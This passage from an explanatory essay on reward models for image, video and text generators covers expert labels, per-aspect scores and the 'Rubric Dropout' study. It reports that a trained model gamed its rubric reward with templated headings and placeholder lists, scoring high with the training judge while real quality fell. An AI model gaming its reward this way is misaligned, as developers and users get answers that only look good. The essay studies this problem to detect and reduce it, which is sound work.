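This is some of the best evidence that expert labels can improve a generator, because the test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the images. Even a tenth of the labels, about 400, had a noticeable effect. The study didn't compare experts with lay annotators, but an untrained person seems very unlikely to spot a faulty basophil.

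The study is not evidence for separate scores, since the reward model learned one verdict per image. Separate labels might have helped to fix the remaining errors. After training, 60% of the monocytes were still implausible, and a yes/no verdict can't show whether the fault was usually in the nucleus or elsewhere. But experts' judgements can be valuable in training even when the reward model reduces them to one number, as with the designers' sketches on web pages.

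### Rubric dropout

Breaking a reward into many criteria doesn't stop a generator from gaming it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to separate test questions.

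On the medical test, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. The model had come to use templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists. These meet a criterion such as "well-organised", which appears in many rubrics, whatever the answer contains.

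Rubric dropout removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra grading.

On average, dropout scales each answer's advantage over the others by a constant factor, but it makes advantages that rest on few criteria less dependable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by a quarter of a point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both keep an average lead of half a point, but the standard deviation of that lead is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

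The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score still fell more than 16 points from its peak. In both fields, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who has no better judge to show when to stop. The gains were less consistent for smaller models, and each setting was run only once.

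Related criteria should be removed together. If three nearly identical criteria each have an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing them as a block raises this to 50%, and it improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most lowered the late medical score to 27.0%, below the score with no intervention, possibly because these were the criteria the model was learning to game.

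Nobody seems to have tried this with learned per-aspect scores. Leaving out a random selection of heads at each step would be easy, but there are usually only a few heads, and dropping half of them would change little if they had all learned the same shortcut.

### What separate scores reveal during training

Per-aspect scores are good at showing trade-offs. In the CogVideoX runs, the total score rose, and only the separate scores showed that motion had fallen. A developer who sees this can stop the run, raise the weight on motion, or add a target for it. This works only if someone measures every aspect, not just the one in training, as with the LexReward generators.

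Separate scores are much worse at showing that the generator has learned to exploit one of them. A typography score rises both when the lettering improves and when the generator finds a style of lettering that the reward model overrates. In the late stages of the medical dropout experiment, the model trained on the full rubric earned an average of 98% of the available reward on its training prompts. A chart of each criterion would have looked nearly perfect while the quality of the answers was falling. Separate scores also cannot reveal problems in a quality that none of them measures, such as the movement of objects in VisionReward's videos.

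Finding such problems requires a measure that was not used in training, such as the extra rubrics in RL-XAR. Fresh expert judgements are safer, because two language-model judges may share a bias. They needn't be very expensive. Having designers compare outputs from two stages of training on 400 prompts would cost $240 at 60 cents a choice, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The designers should compare the outputs overall as well as by aspect, because the fault may not be in any of the listed aspects.
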